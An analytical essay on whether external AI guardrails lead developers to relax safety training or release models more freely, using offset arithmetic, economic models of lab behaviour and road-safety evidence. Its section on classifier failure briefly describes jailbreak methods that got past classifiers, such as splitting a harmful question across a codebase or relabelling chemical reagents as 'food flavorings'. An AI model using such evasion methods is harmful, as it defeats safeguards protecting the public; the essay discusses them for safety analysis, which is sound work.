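# Risk compensation when AI developers rely on external guardrails

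## What external guardrails are, and why they might make developers less careful

External guardrails are checks outside an AI model that screen what users send to it, what it writes back, or what actions it takes. Companies that build or sell large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these guardrails to stop people from getting help with things like biological weapons or computer break-ins. Most guardrails are classifiers, which are AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that sort text into harmful and harmless.

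Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection has made an activity safer, or made it seem safer. A common example is a driver who goes faster in a car with better brakes. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the gains from car safety rules in roughly this way. In AI, the worry is that a developer with a good classifier will train the model itself less carefully, release it more freely, or promise customers more than the classifier can deliver. A classifier's test scores can't show whether this happens, because it depends on how developers behave once they have the classifier.

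### Safety inside the model and around it

Developers can build safety into a model through safety training, which adjusts the model until it declines harmful requests by itself. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, the company trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. But training leaves gaps, which people find with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop. Some jailbreaks use very long text, while others only change the style of the request, for instance with odd capital letters.

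Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. Typically, one filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and another checks the response before it reaches the user. Most production systems now work this way, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). Large developers combine these filters with safety training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's combination of safety training and input and output classifiers as defence in depth. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that although developers had made progress against jailbreaks, attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

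The two layers are easiest to see when a company sells the same model with and without the outer layer. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and hand them to a less capable model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

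To build a classifier, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. Claude then generates many sample prompts and answers for each kind of content, and the developers create more by translating these into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from all these samples to distinguish allowed content from blocked content. In use, it scores each exchange, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

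Wherever the developer sets that threshold, the classifier will make two kinds of mistakes. It will let some harmful cases through, and the share it misses is its false negative rate. It will also make the product decline some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Anthropic chose to be strict with Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier had cut these interventions by about 85% by August.

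Classifiers also use computation, though much less than they used to. Anthropic's first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, put the newer system at about 1% extra computation and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. The newer system saves computation by screening in two stages. A lightweight check looks at all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger check that uses more computation. The first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. This blurs the line between internal and external a little, but the probe counts here as an external guardrail because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that the reasoning model it uses as a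 safety check had taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

Developers have good engineering reasons to prefer external guardrails when a new problem turns up. Training the model itself to be robust risks side effects on its performance and makes it harder to patch, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues noted in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A developer can rewrite a classifier's constitution and retrain the classifier without changing the model. Because this safeguard is cheap, quick to fix and separate from the product's main selling point, a busy company might come to rely on it.

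### Three separate claims

People who worry about this tend to run three claims together, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Developers may do less safety training once they have a classifier. This is a form of crowding out, which means doing less safety work of one's own because someone or something else already provides safety. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose a company sets a target for how often the finished product may give a harmful answer, and the classifier alone is enough to meet it. Another month of safety training then wouldn't improve any number the company tracks, and it might make the model refuse more harmless questions.

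A test of the finished product could hide weak training. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured separately how often an AI agent attempted a violation and how often the violation took effect. Under what the paper calls "complexity stressors", Meta's Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%. Looking only at outcomes, a mistake the paper calls the guardrail fallacy, would have missed half of the attempts. This explains how a developer could fail to notice weak training, but it doesn't show that a classifier caused any.

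Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI had strengthened its classifiers for GPT-5.6, and for the next model, Astra, it put more work into the model layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added that the classifiers which watch for unauthorised actions by the model cannot replace good alignment, meaning a model that behaves properly without them. So crowding out is not automatic. Still, nobody outside the company can tell how much training Astra would have had if OpenAI had owned no classifiers, and that comparison is needed to judge whether the classifiers reduced it.

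The claim about release is risk compensation in the strict sense. A developer with a safeguard releases a more capable model, or releases the same model sooner and to more people. This can happen only if the developer would otherwise have held something back. Fable 5 looks like an example. Anthropic wrote that the broad biology classifier let it release the model while it was still refining the safeguards, and that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier was meant to allow a faster release. Whether the public ended up at more risk depends on how much harm the classifier prevents compared with how much the earlier release makes possible.

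Marketing that overstates what a safeguard does can also give a false sense of safety to users and to deployers, the companies that build products on a model someone else trained. These customers may then drop their own checks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, reported this fear for *Fortune* after OpenAI released two classifiers that anyone could download. Security experts told Nolan that attackers could study the classifiers for weak spots while the companies using them felt protected. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentioned a method that had got past every major developer's safeguards around 95% of the time, but he still thought the release worthwhile because the tools would stop less determined people. A classifier that stops casual misuse is useful, but it becomes a hazard when customers believe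 it stops everyone. The experts were predicting how customers would react and offered no measurements of what customers believed.

Moral hazard is often discussed alongside risk compensation, but it means taking less care because others bear part of the cost of failure, as when a car owner stops locking the doors after buying theft insurance. A developer that relies on guardrails can put less effort into its own safety training, or release models too freely, even if it pays for all the damage itself, because it now thinks damage is less likely. Moral hazard also doesn't require a guardrail. If the victims of a cyberattack pay for it and the developer does not, the developer has a reason to be careless whether or not it has a classifier. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) makes a similar distinction in the debate over solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting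 sunlight. It argues that "moral hazard" may be a misnomer where no higher authority, such as a government, shields people from the consequences of what they do.

The right remedy for a deployer that skips its own safety checks depends on why it skips them. If it trusts the developer's classifier too much, accurate figures on the false negative rate should help. If it expects the developer to take the blame, those figures won't change its behavior, and the remedy is to make the deployer liable.

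### The offset

To say how much of a safeguard's benefit changed behaviour has cancelled, one needs a measure. The offset compares the reduction in risk that people actually got with the reduction they would have got if nobody had changed what they did:

offset = 1 − (actual risk reduction ÷ risk reduction expected with unchanged behaviour)

An offset of 0% means the safeguard reduces risk by the full amount expected. At 100%, risk is the same as it was before the safeguard, and above 100% it is higher. The offset can also be negative, if the developer becomes more careful after adding the safeguard.

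In an invented example, a trained model answers 5% of 1,000 harmful requests, so 50 harmful answers get through. The developer adds a classifier that misses 4% of these, which leaves 2, a reduction of 48. The developer then relaxes safety training, and the model alone would answer 40% of the requests, or 400. The classifier misses 4% of those, so 16 get through. The actual reduction is 34 instead of 48, so the relaxed training has offset 14/48, or 29%, of the expected reduction. The example treats all harmful answers as equally bad and assumes that the classifier is no more likely to miss a request that fooled the model than any other.

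| Invented case | Harmful requests | Model answers | Classifier misses | Harmful answers that get through | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 1,000 | 5% | (none) | 50 | (none) |
| Classifier, same training | 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 2 | 0% |
| Classifier, relaxed training | 1,000 | 40% | 4% | 16 | 29% |
| Classifier, no safety training | 1,000 | 100% | 4% | 40 | 79% |
| Relaxed training, more requests | 3,125 | 40% | 4% | 50 | 100% |
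| Relaxed training, classifier under attack | 1,000 | 40% | 12.5% | 50 | 100% |

Weaker training alone cannot cancel the benefit of this classifier. Even if the model answered everything, 40 harmful answers would get through, fewer than the original 50. This guarantee holds only if the classifier misses a smaller share of requests than the trained model used to answer. If the trained model had answered only 1%, 10 harmful answers would have gotten through, and replacing all its safety training with the same classifier would quadruple that number.

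Safety training alone has often been the weaker layer against skilled attackers, which makes the condition easier to meet. In Anthropic's first tests, Claude without classifiers blocked only 14% of a set of advanced jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that guarded two different Claude models. They justified the comparison by arguing that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier's.

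Greater exposure is more dangerous. If harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 3,125 while training is lax, the total returns to 50. A wider release could cause that increase. A more capable model could have the same effect without any extra requests if each harmful answer did about three times as much damage. If training stayed at its old strength, harmful requests would have to rise to 25,000 to bring the total back to 50.

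A full offset can also happen when a classifier fails under attack. In the example, once training is lax, a false negative rate of 12.5% is enough. Cunningham and colleagues described attackers who hid a harmful question in pieces across a codebase and had the model reassemble it, and others who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the output looked innocent. While the classifier works, it hides most of the effect of relaxing training, but if an attack defeats it completely, the carefully trained model lets 50 answers through and the relaxed one lets through 400.

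The shakiest assumption is that the two layers fail independently. Suppose the same cleverly worded requests fool both, so that the 40 the classifier misses are all among the 50 the trained model answers. The classifier then prevents only 10 harmful answers, compared with 48 in the independent case. Relaxing the training to 40% adds no harmful answers, because the classifier catches every newly answered request. The offset is zero, even though the classifier does little against the attackers whose requests fool the trained model. A low offset therefore doesn't prove that the product is safe.

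A positive offset also doesn't prove that the developer did wrong. In the relaxed case, the public faces 16 harmful answers instead of 50, and users may have gained a model that refuses fewer harmless questions. Moving effort from one layer to another can be a sensible response to a new one. Reynolds's *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern* makes the same point about climate policy, arguing that if a new way of limiting the harm arrives, cutting back somewhat on the old one could leave people and the environment better off. Evidence that a developer trains its model differently behind a classifier is a reason to measure both the offset and the benefits before calling the change harmful.

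## Economic models of when added safety leads to added risk

A classifier's net benefit depends on how the developer responds to it, and several researchers have built small mathematical models of that response. The models identify conditions under which a rational developer would cancel a safety gain, or more than cancel it, and researchers can check some of those conditions against what companies do. Nobody has fitted the models to data from AI companies, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the gain is lost for any real product.

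### One lab and one decision

The economist Philip Trammell published the simplest model in 2024. An AI lab chooses a number, C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely the lab releases it. People outside the lab have already done some amount of safety work, S. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival and gives it the probability

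survival = e^(−C/S)

If C is 0, survival is certain. As C rises survival becomes less likely, but it falls more slowly when S is large.

The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the system. Trammell measures C by what it is worth to the lab, so each extra unit of C adds exactly one unit of value. The lab picks C to maximise

expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

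Raising C a little increases the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and it reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab keeps raising C as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when they are equal, which happens at

C = S − k

Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives the same answer. If S is no larger than k, even the first step costs more than it brings, so the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. Otherwise, putting S − k in place of C gives

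survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

The only place S appears now is in k/S. If k is positive, more safety work makes k/S smaller, and survival becomes less likely.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and survival is 0.61. Doubling the safety work to S = 4 would raise survival to 0.78 if the lab left C at 1, but the lab now prefers C = 3, and survival falls to 0.47. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises from 39% to 53% instead of falling to 22%, which is an offset of 178%.

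Doubling S halves the proportional loss from each step, so the lab raises C until C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k is fixed at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. Capability therefore grows faster than safety work, and the risk depends on the ratio between them.

The lab's choice makes sense by its own standards, since its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89 and would have been only 1.56 if it had left C at 1. Anyone who shares the lab's values and beliefs should welcome the safety work even though it makes catastrophe more likely. But someone who values life without the system at 10 instead of 1 would see their expected value fall from 6.7 to 6.1. One commenter doubted that lab leaders and safety researchers differ this much in what they value, and thought they mostly disagree about the size of the risk. Trammell still expected some difference in values, but agreed that beliefs could matter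 more.

### Why the curve turns up again

Without a limit on C, survival keeps falling towards 0.37 as safety work increases. Trammell thinks having no limit is unrealistic, because extra capability costs money and past some point wouldn't be worth having even if it were perfectly safe. If C can't go above 3, more safety work raises survival again once the lab reaches that cap.

| Safety work S | C without a cap | Survival without a cap | C with a cap of 3 | Survival with a cap of 3 |
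|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

With the cap, survival is U-shaped in S. It starts at 0.61 at S = 2, returns to that value only at S = 6, and reaches 0.78 at S = 12. The offset from S = 2 to S = 12 is 45%, so most of the benefit remains. Looking only at S = 2 to 4 would suggest that safety work is harmful, and looking only at S = 4 to 12 would show no compensation.

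Trammell uses flying as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more accidents. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

### What the result depends on

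The effect of safety work depends on the sign of k. With k = 0, the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, an offset of 100%. With k below 0, the lab thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, and safety work helps. At k = −1, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts survival from 0.22 to 0.29. Survival would have reached 0.47 if the lab had left C alone, so the offset is still 75%. Oddly, the lab most desperate to deploy is the one whose safety work does some good, because it was already taking so much risk that it has less reason to take more.

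Trammell thinks a positive k is the most plausible case. He also showed that the k = 0 result doesn't depend on the exact survival formula. A reader had pointed out that some uses of AI carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas e^(−C/S) implies that any capability above zero adds some risk. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. He also tried survival = 1 − C²/S, which stays almost flat at first. With k = 0, the lab then chooses a C that makes survival two thirds, whatever S is.

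A more important assumption is that safety work helps more at higher levels of capability. Trammell explains this with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If the government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper and the shopper buys more of them, but not necessarily more potatoes. Similarly, a lab gives up some probability of survival to gain capability. Safety work of this kind reduces how much it must give up for each gain, so the lab chooses more capability. Trammell therefore recommends looking for safety work that makes the system a lab was already going to release much safer, without doing the same for the stronger system it was holding back.

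The lab may also misjudge how safe its system is. Suppose it always acts as if twice as much safety work had been done. With k = 1, it chooses C = 3 at S = 2, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses C = 7, and survival is 0.17. Overconfidence makes survival less likely at both levels, and extra safety work still lowers it, as before.

Compensation grows when the lab overrates the improvement itself. Suppose the lab correctly judges that S = 2, then adopts a measure that raises S to 4 but believes it has raised S to 6. It moves to C = 5, and survival is 0.29, whereas a well-informed lab would have ended at 0.47. If the measure does nothing and the lab believes it has doubled S, the lab moves to C = 3 and survival drops to 0.22. A lab that failed to notice a real improvement would leave C at 1 and get the full benefit, so Trammell prefers safety work that people underrate.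 One commenter suggested putting effort into telling people when a measure does less than they think.

### The restraint objection

A commenter on Trammell's article raised the main objection, which is that compensation requires a lab that is holding back because of safety concerns. If developers already build and release as much as they would in a world without danger, extra safety won't lead them to do more, so safety work reduces risk. The commenter didn't think developers were showing much restraint at the time, and thought they might never do so.

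Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had no firm view on how large the effect is for AI, but he thought there was a good chance restraint would grow. AI systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear of accidents wasn't holding developers back much. A future system might offer enormous benefits if it worked and a serious risk of disaster if it didn't. A lab would then stop well short of what it would do if the system were safe, and safety work could remove much of that restraint. Heroin is his example of strong restraint. People apparently find it more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer use it because it is so dangerous. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually kill more people than alcohol does now.

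The commenter accepted that this future was realistic but still thought safety work would help in it. When developers are holding back, much of the danger comes from whichever one worries least and goes ahead. Much technical safety research makes such an outlier less likely by giving developers a shared picture of how high the risks are. This seems right for research that measures danger, but it applies less to a classifier, which mainly reduces one company's risk and only incidentally reveals how dangerous the underlying model is.

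I find the restraint condition the most useful part of the model because it concerns whether companies are delaying or limiting releases for safety reasons, which we can observe.

### Competition between developers

The lab in Trammell's model has no rivals. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added rivals in their safety-performance tradeoff model. The research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn this model into an interactive tool. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, introduces the tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* by asking whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems.

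Each company in the model chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve, so that a system of any given performance is now safer. Companies then trade some of the added safety for performance because each wants to beat the others, and this competition can erase the entire safety gain.

A simple contest, invented for illustration, shows how competition can cancel out a safety improvement. Two identical companies compete for a fixed prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and the chance of avoiding one is e^(−combined performance/S), where a larger S means safer technology. A company without a rival would win anyway, so it would choose the lowest performance it could and take almost no risk. When two companies are level at performance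 c, a small increase by one raises its chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2c) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Each company therefore chooses c = S/2, where the two rates are equal. Their combined performance is then S, so the chance of survival is about 0.37 for any S. If a breakthrough doubles S, both companies double their performance and the chance of survival stays the same.

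The gain does persist at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which higher performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose neither company in the invented contest can raise its performance above 2. Moving from S = 2 to S = 4 leaves survival unchanged, because both companies go from 1 to 2. Moving from S = 4 to S = 8 raises survival from 0.37 to 0.61, because neither can go any higher. In the interactive tool, too, small safety insights make no difference until companies reach the boundary. Modeling Cooperation concluded that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety, since those companies are already at the boundary. This is the restraint objection applied to companies with rivals.

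Modeling Cooperation is much less worried than Trammell about outright backfire. Its tool can produce cases where a safety improvement raises total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. The group considers both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell gets backfire without any race, but his survival formula builds in the first assumption, since extra safety work lets the lab raise capability in proportion at no extra risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a given safety measure keeps working as systems get stronger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe of races between states, leaves more room for backfire. It finds that when competitors aren't deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse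 the effect of making those technologies safer.

Safety progress can also make racing less attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. A firm that gets ahead of the threshold exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger of being ahead is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety, and in between either outcome is possible. Safety improvements that raise the threshold faster therefore encourage restraint, while those that make it less dangerous to pass the threshold encourage racing.

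Both firms in that model can see what the other is doing. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. People may also respond to risk less neatly than these firms do. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe choices followed the state of the competition more than the level of risk.

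### Developers and deployers

A deployer shares the safety work with the model's developer, and each would prefer the other to pay for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the deployer can then add more before selling the product. Each pays for its own contribution, with costs that rise as the square of the amount added, and they share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, in which case both get nothing.

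In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety. If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. If a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing, knowing that the deployer must reach that level on its own to stay in the market. Safety falls to 0.49.

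That drop is tiny, but under the same formulas a weaker rule reduces safety more. The developer stops investing once the floor passes 0.375, so a floor of 0.38 cuts safety by about a quarter.

| Minimum safety | Developer's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
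| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last row shows the remedy Laufer and colleagues propose. When both companies must meet a suitable minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than without regulation. Each would have liked to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule assures each that the other will. Regulating the developer alone never backfires in the model.

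The backfire occurs only when the floor is below the level of safety the market had already produced. A wider range of floors causes it when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. In a fuller version of the model, companies invest in performance as well as safety. For this version, the researchers proved that some weak rule backfires whenever each company would have made both kinds of investment without regulation, as long as costs are quadratic and the two kinds don't interfere with each other too much. Their proofs cover only one deployer, and they left competition among deployers for later work.

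Tsoy (2026) included that competition in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and found no backfire. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents such as a travel company's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Each firm has a target for total safety investment, counts the provider's contribution towards it, and pays for the rest. If the target is 100, the firm adds 40 when the provider supplies 60, and 10 when the provider supplies 90. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than 100. The offset in investment is therefore 100% up to the target and 0% beyond it, so extra investment by the provider never lowers the total.

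Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, though strict ones can drive companies out of the market. The analysis covers everyday failures and excludes catastrophic risks, so it offers little reassurance about the biology and cybersecurity misuse that the strictest classifiers are meant to stop.

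Moral hazard between developer and deployer depends on how the law and their contract divide the cost of accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to AI, drawing on Steven Shavell's work. When several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the losses encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. A contract between developer and deployer can divide the losses between them, but it does not compensate the person who was harmed.

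Prices can partly correct this. In Tsoy's model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens but still invests in safety, because firms will pay more for access to a safer AI model. However, the provider captures only part of the value it creates because each firm bargains separately over its fee. The firms might all be better off paying the provider for more safety work, but separate negotiations don't produce that outcome.

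### Safeguards chosen to satisfy outsiders

All of these models assume that companies buy safety because it works. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains when that assumption fails. It starts with a developer that shares the safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind. Such a developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, so cheaper safety techniques lead directly to more safety.

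A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees aims instead to satisfy them. External assessors who must defend their judgement to an audience will concentrate on what they can justify to that audience, and the company will improve those things. Whether the company adopts a measure then depends on how easy it is to explain and verify and which groups happen to like it, as well as on its cost. Redwood warns that the effort can be wasted on "safety theater".

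This can look like risk compensation even if the developer wants to take no more risk than before. A company adds a visible safeguard, outsiders relax, and the company releases a model that those outsiders would otherwise have opposed. In Trammell's terms, the restraint came from the outsiders, so the effect depends on how much safer they believe the system is. Redwood's account is an argument about incentives and includes no data on how often companies behave this way.

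### What the models predict for classifiers

Trammell's formula can translate a classifier's false negative rate into a change in S. If C/S is the expected number of catastrophic misuses, survival is the chance that none happens. A classifier that misses half of them, whatever the model's capability, halves C/S, which has the same effect as doubling S. A lab with k = 1 and S = 2 would respond by raising C from 1 to 3, and survival would fall from 0.61 to 0.47. A classifier that misses only 4% multiplies S by 25. If C can't go above 3, survival then rises to 0.94. With that cap, a classifier raises survival only if its false negative rate is below one third. Without a cap, survival falls to 0.38 even with the 4% classifier.

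The parameters are invented, but the example gives some reason to think that a mediocre classifier is more dangerous than a very good one, both because it misses more attacks and because it may be just good enough to justify a release. The worst case is a classifier that fails after the release. If a new jailbreak defeats it completely, S drops back to 2 while C is still 3, and survival is 0.22.

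When developers compete, a classifier's effect on risk depends on who has it. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk can fall when only the leader's safety improves, or when safety insights don't carry over to higher performance. Competition is therefore more likely to erase the benefit of a classifier that every company can download than of one that only the leading developer owns. A classifier that works on current models but would fail on much stronger ones gives developers less reason to build the stronger ones, provided they know its limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a classifier that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research would encourage racing, while steady progress in the research itself would encourage restraint.

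The predicted response depends on who adds the protection. If a regulator required deployers to run a filter weaker than their products' existing protection, Laufer and colleagues' model implies that the developer would cut its own safety training. If the developer instead built a better classifier into its service, Tsoy's model implies that deployers would remove some of their own checks, and that total safety would stay the same until the developer's contribution exceeded the level of safety the deployers originally wanted.

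Redwood's account predicts that developers under outside pressure will favour classifiers with results they can show, such as a high block rate on a published set of jailbreaks, over work on unpublished attacks. This need not be bad, since Redwood has itself favoured AI control (safeguards designed to work even if the model misbehaves) partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check a model's alignment.

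## Evidence from roads, racing and nuclear security

In the economic models, a safety gain can vanish when danger had been discouraging someone from taking risks, or when competition rewards taking more risk. Researchers have spent about fifty years testing whether people behave this way, mostly on roads. Drivers aren't companies, and some of the best-known road results have held up poorly. But the road studies show how hard it is to measure an offset, and they give some idea of when to expect one.

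### Peltzman and the highway death rate

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required car makers to fit new safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, cars had to have a padded dashboard, a second braking circuit in case the first failed, a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash, a windshield that was harder to break through, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. In a 1975 article, Sam Peltzman concluded that these features had saved no lives.

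Peltzman predicted what the death rate would have been without the rules. According to a literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, he related the death rate before regulation to income, alcohol, young drivers, speed, the cost of an accident and a time trend, then used that equation to project the rate for the regulated years. If the safety features had saved lives, actual deaths should have been below the projection, but they weren't. A comparison across states gave the same result. Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had become more common.

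The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman's conclusion that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", an offset of about 100%. His monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Peltzman's conclusion depends on his projection of the death rate. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for the death rate over time and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also found that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important ones, and that his results across states conflicted with his results over time on important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, added that several researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among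 car occupants, and noted that Peltzman worked from trends in published death figures. The study therefore included no direct observations of drivers taking more risk.

His idea spread anyway. By 1984, according to Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, many researchers believed that the standards had failed to save lives because safer cars led to more dangerous driving. But when Robert Crandall and John Graham analyzed data from 1947 to 1981 with controls that Peltzman had lacked, such as the share of driving on rural roads and the average weight of cars, they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than it would take to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.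 Garbacz later reported offsetting after seat-belt laws in New Zealand and the United States, so he wasn't a committed opponent of the theory.

National totals also can't show who is driving the safer cars. If careful people buy new cars first, the effect of their careful driving can be mistaken for an effect of the safety features. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, therefore studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, matching a survey of their cars to the state's accident records. In those years, 271 drivers moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on the chance or severity of an accident. Winston and colleagues interpreted this to mean that drivers had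 traded the extra safety for faster trips.

The study had no data on how fast anyone drove, so the trade is an inference. Only 16 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by a fifth, or about three accidents in 16. No statistical test would detect so small a difference, so airbags that worked as designed, with no change in driving, could have produced the same result.

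The selection problem matters for AI whatever one thinks of the airbag result. If more careful developers are the first to add strong classifiers, their products will look safer for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. A comparison between companies would then underestimate the offset.

### Seat-belt laws and antilock brakes

William Evans and John Graham studied American seat-belt laws using data from all 50 states between 1975 and 1987. Their model allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes in unemployment and miles driven. Deaths of car occupants fell by about 8% after a law, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, deaths rose among people the belts didn't protect, by 8.7% for pedestrians, 14.3% for cyclists and 3.4% for motorcyclists.

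Those percentages don't cancel out, because they apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose that of every 1,000 road deaths in a country, 750 are car occupants, 150 are pedestrians, 75 are motorcyclists and 25 are cyclists. The law would save 60 occupants and cause about 19 more deaths among the other groups. That is an offset of about 32%, which is a concern but far below Peltzman's 100%.

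Andrew Harvey and James Durbin examined Britain's 1983 seat-belt law and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause and left open the possibility that something else had changed, so belted drivers may not have caused the extra deaths.

Studies that observed drivers directly have had mixed results. When Newfoundland introduced a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Observers in both provinces measured speed, following distance, turns in front of oncoming cars and stopping at amber lights. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways, whereas risk compensation would predict faster driving. In the Netherlands, however, Wiel Janssen had people who didn't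 normally wear a belt put one on for a 105 km freeway drive, and they drove faster. A follow-up found that new wearers still sped up and followed other cars more closely.

Antilock brakes let a driver keep steering during a hard stop. They gave researchers a better test of risk compensation because drivers can feel them working. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes early tests in which the brakes shortened stopping distances on wet surfaces. A German engineer predicted from such results that there would be 10 to 15% fewer serious accidents if every car had antilock brakes.

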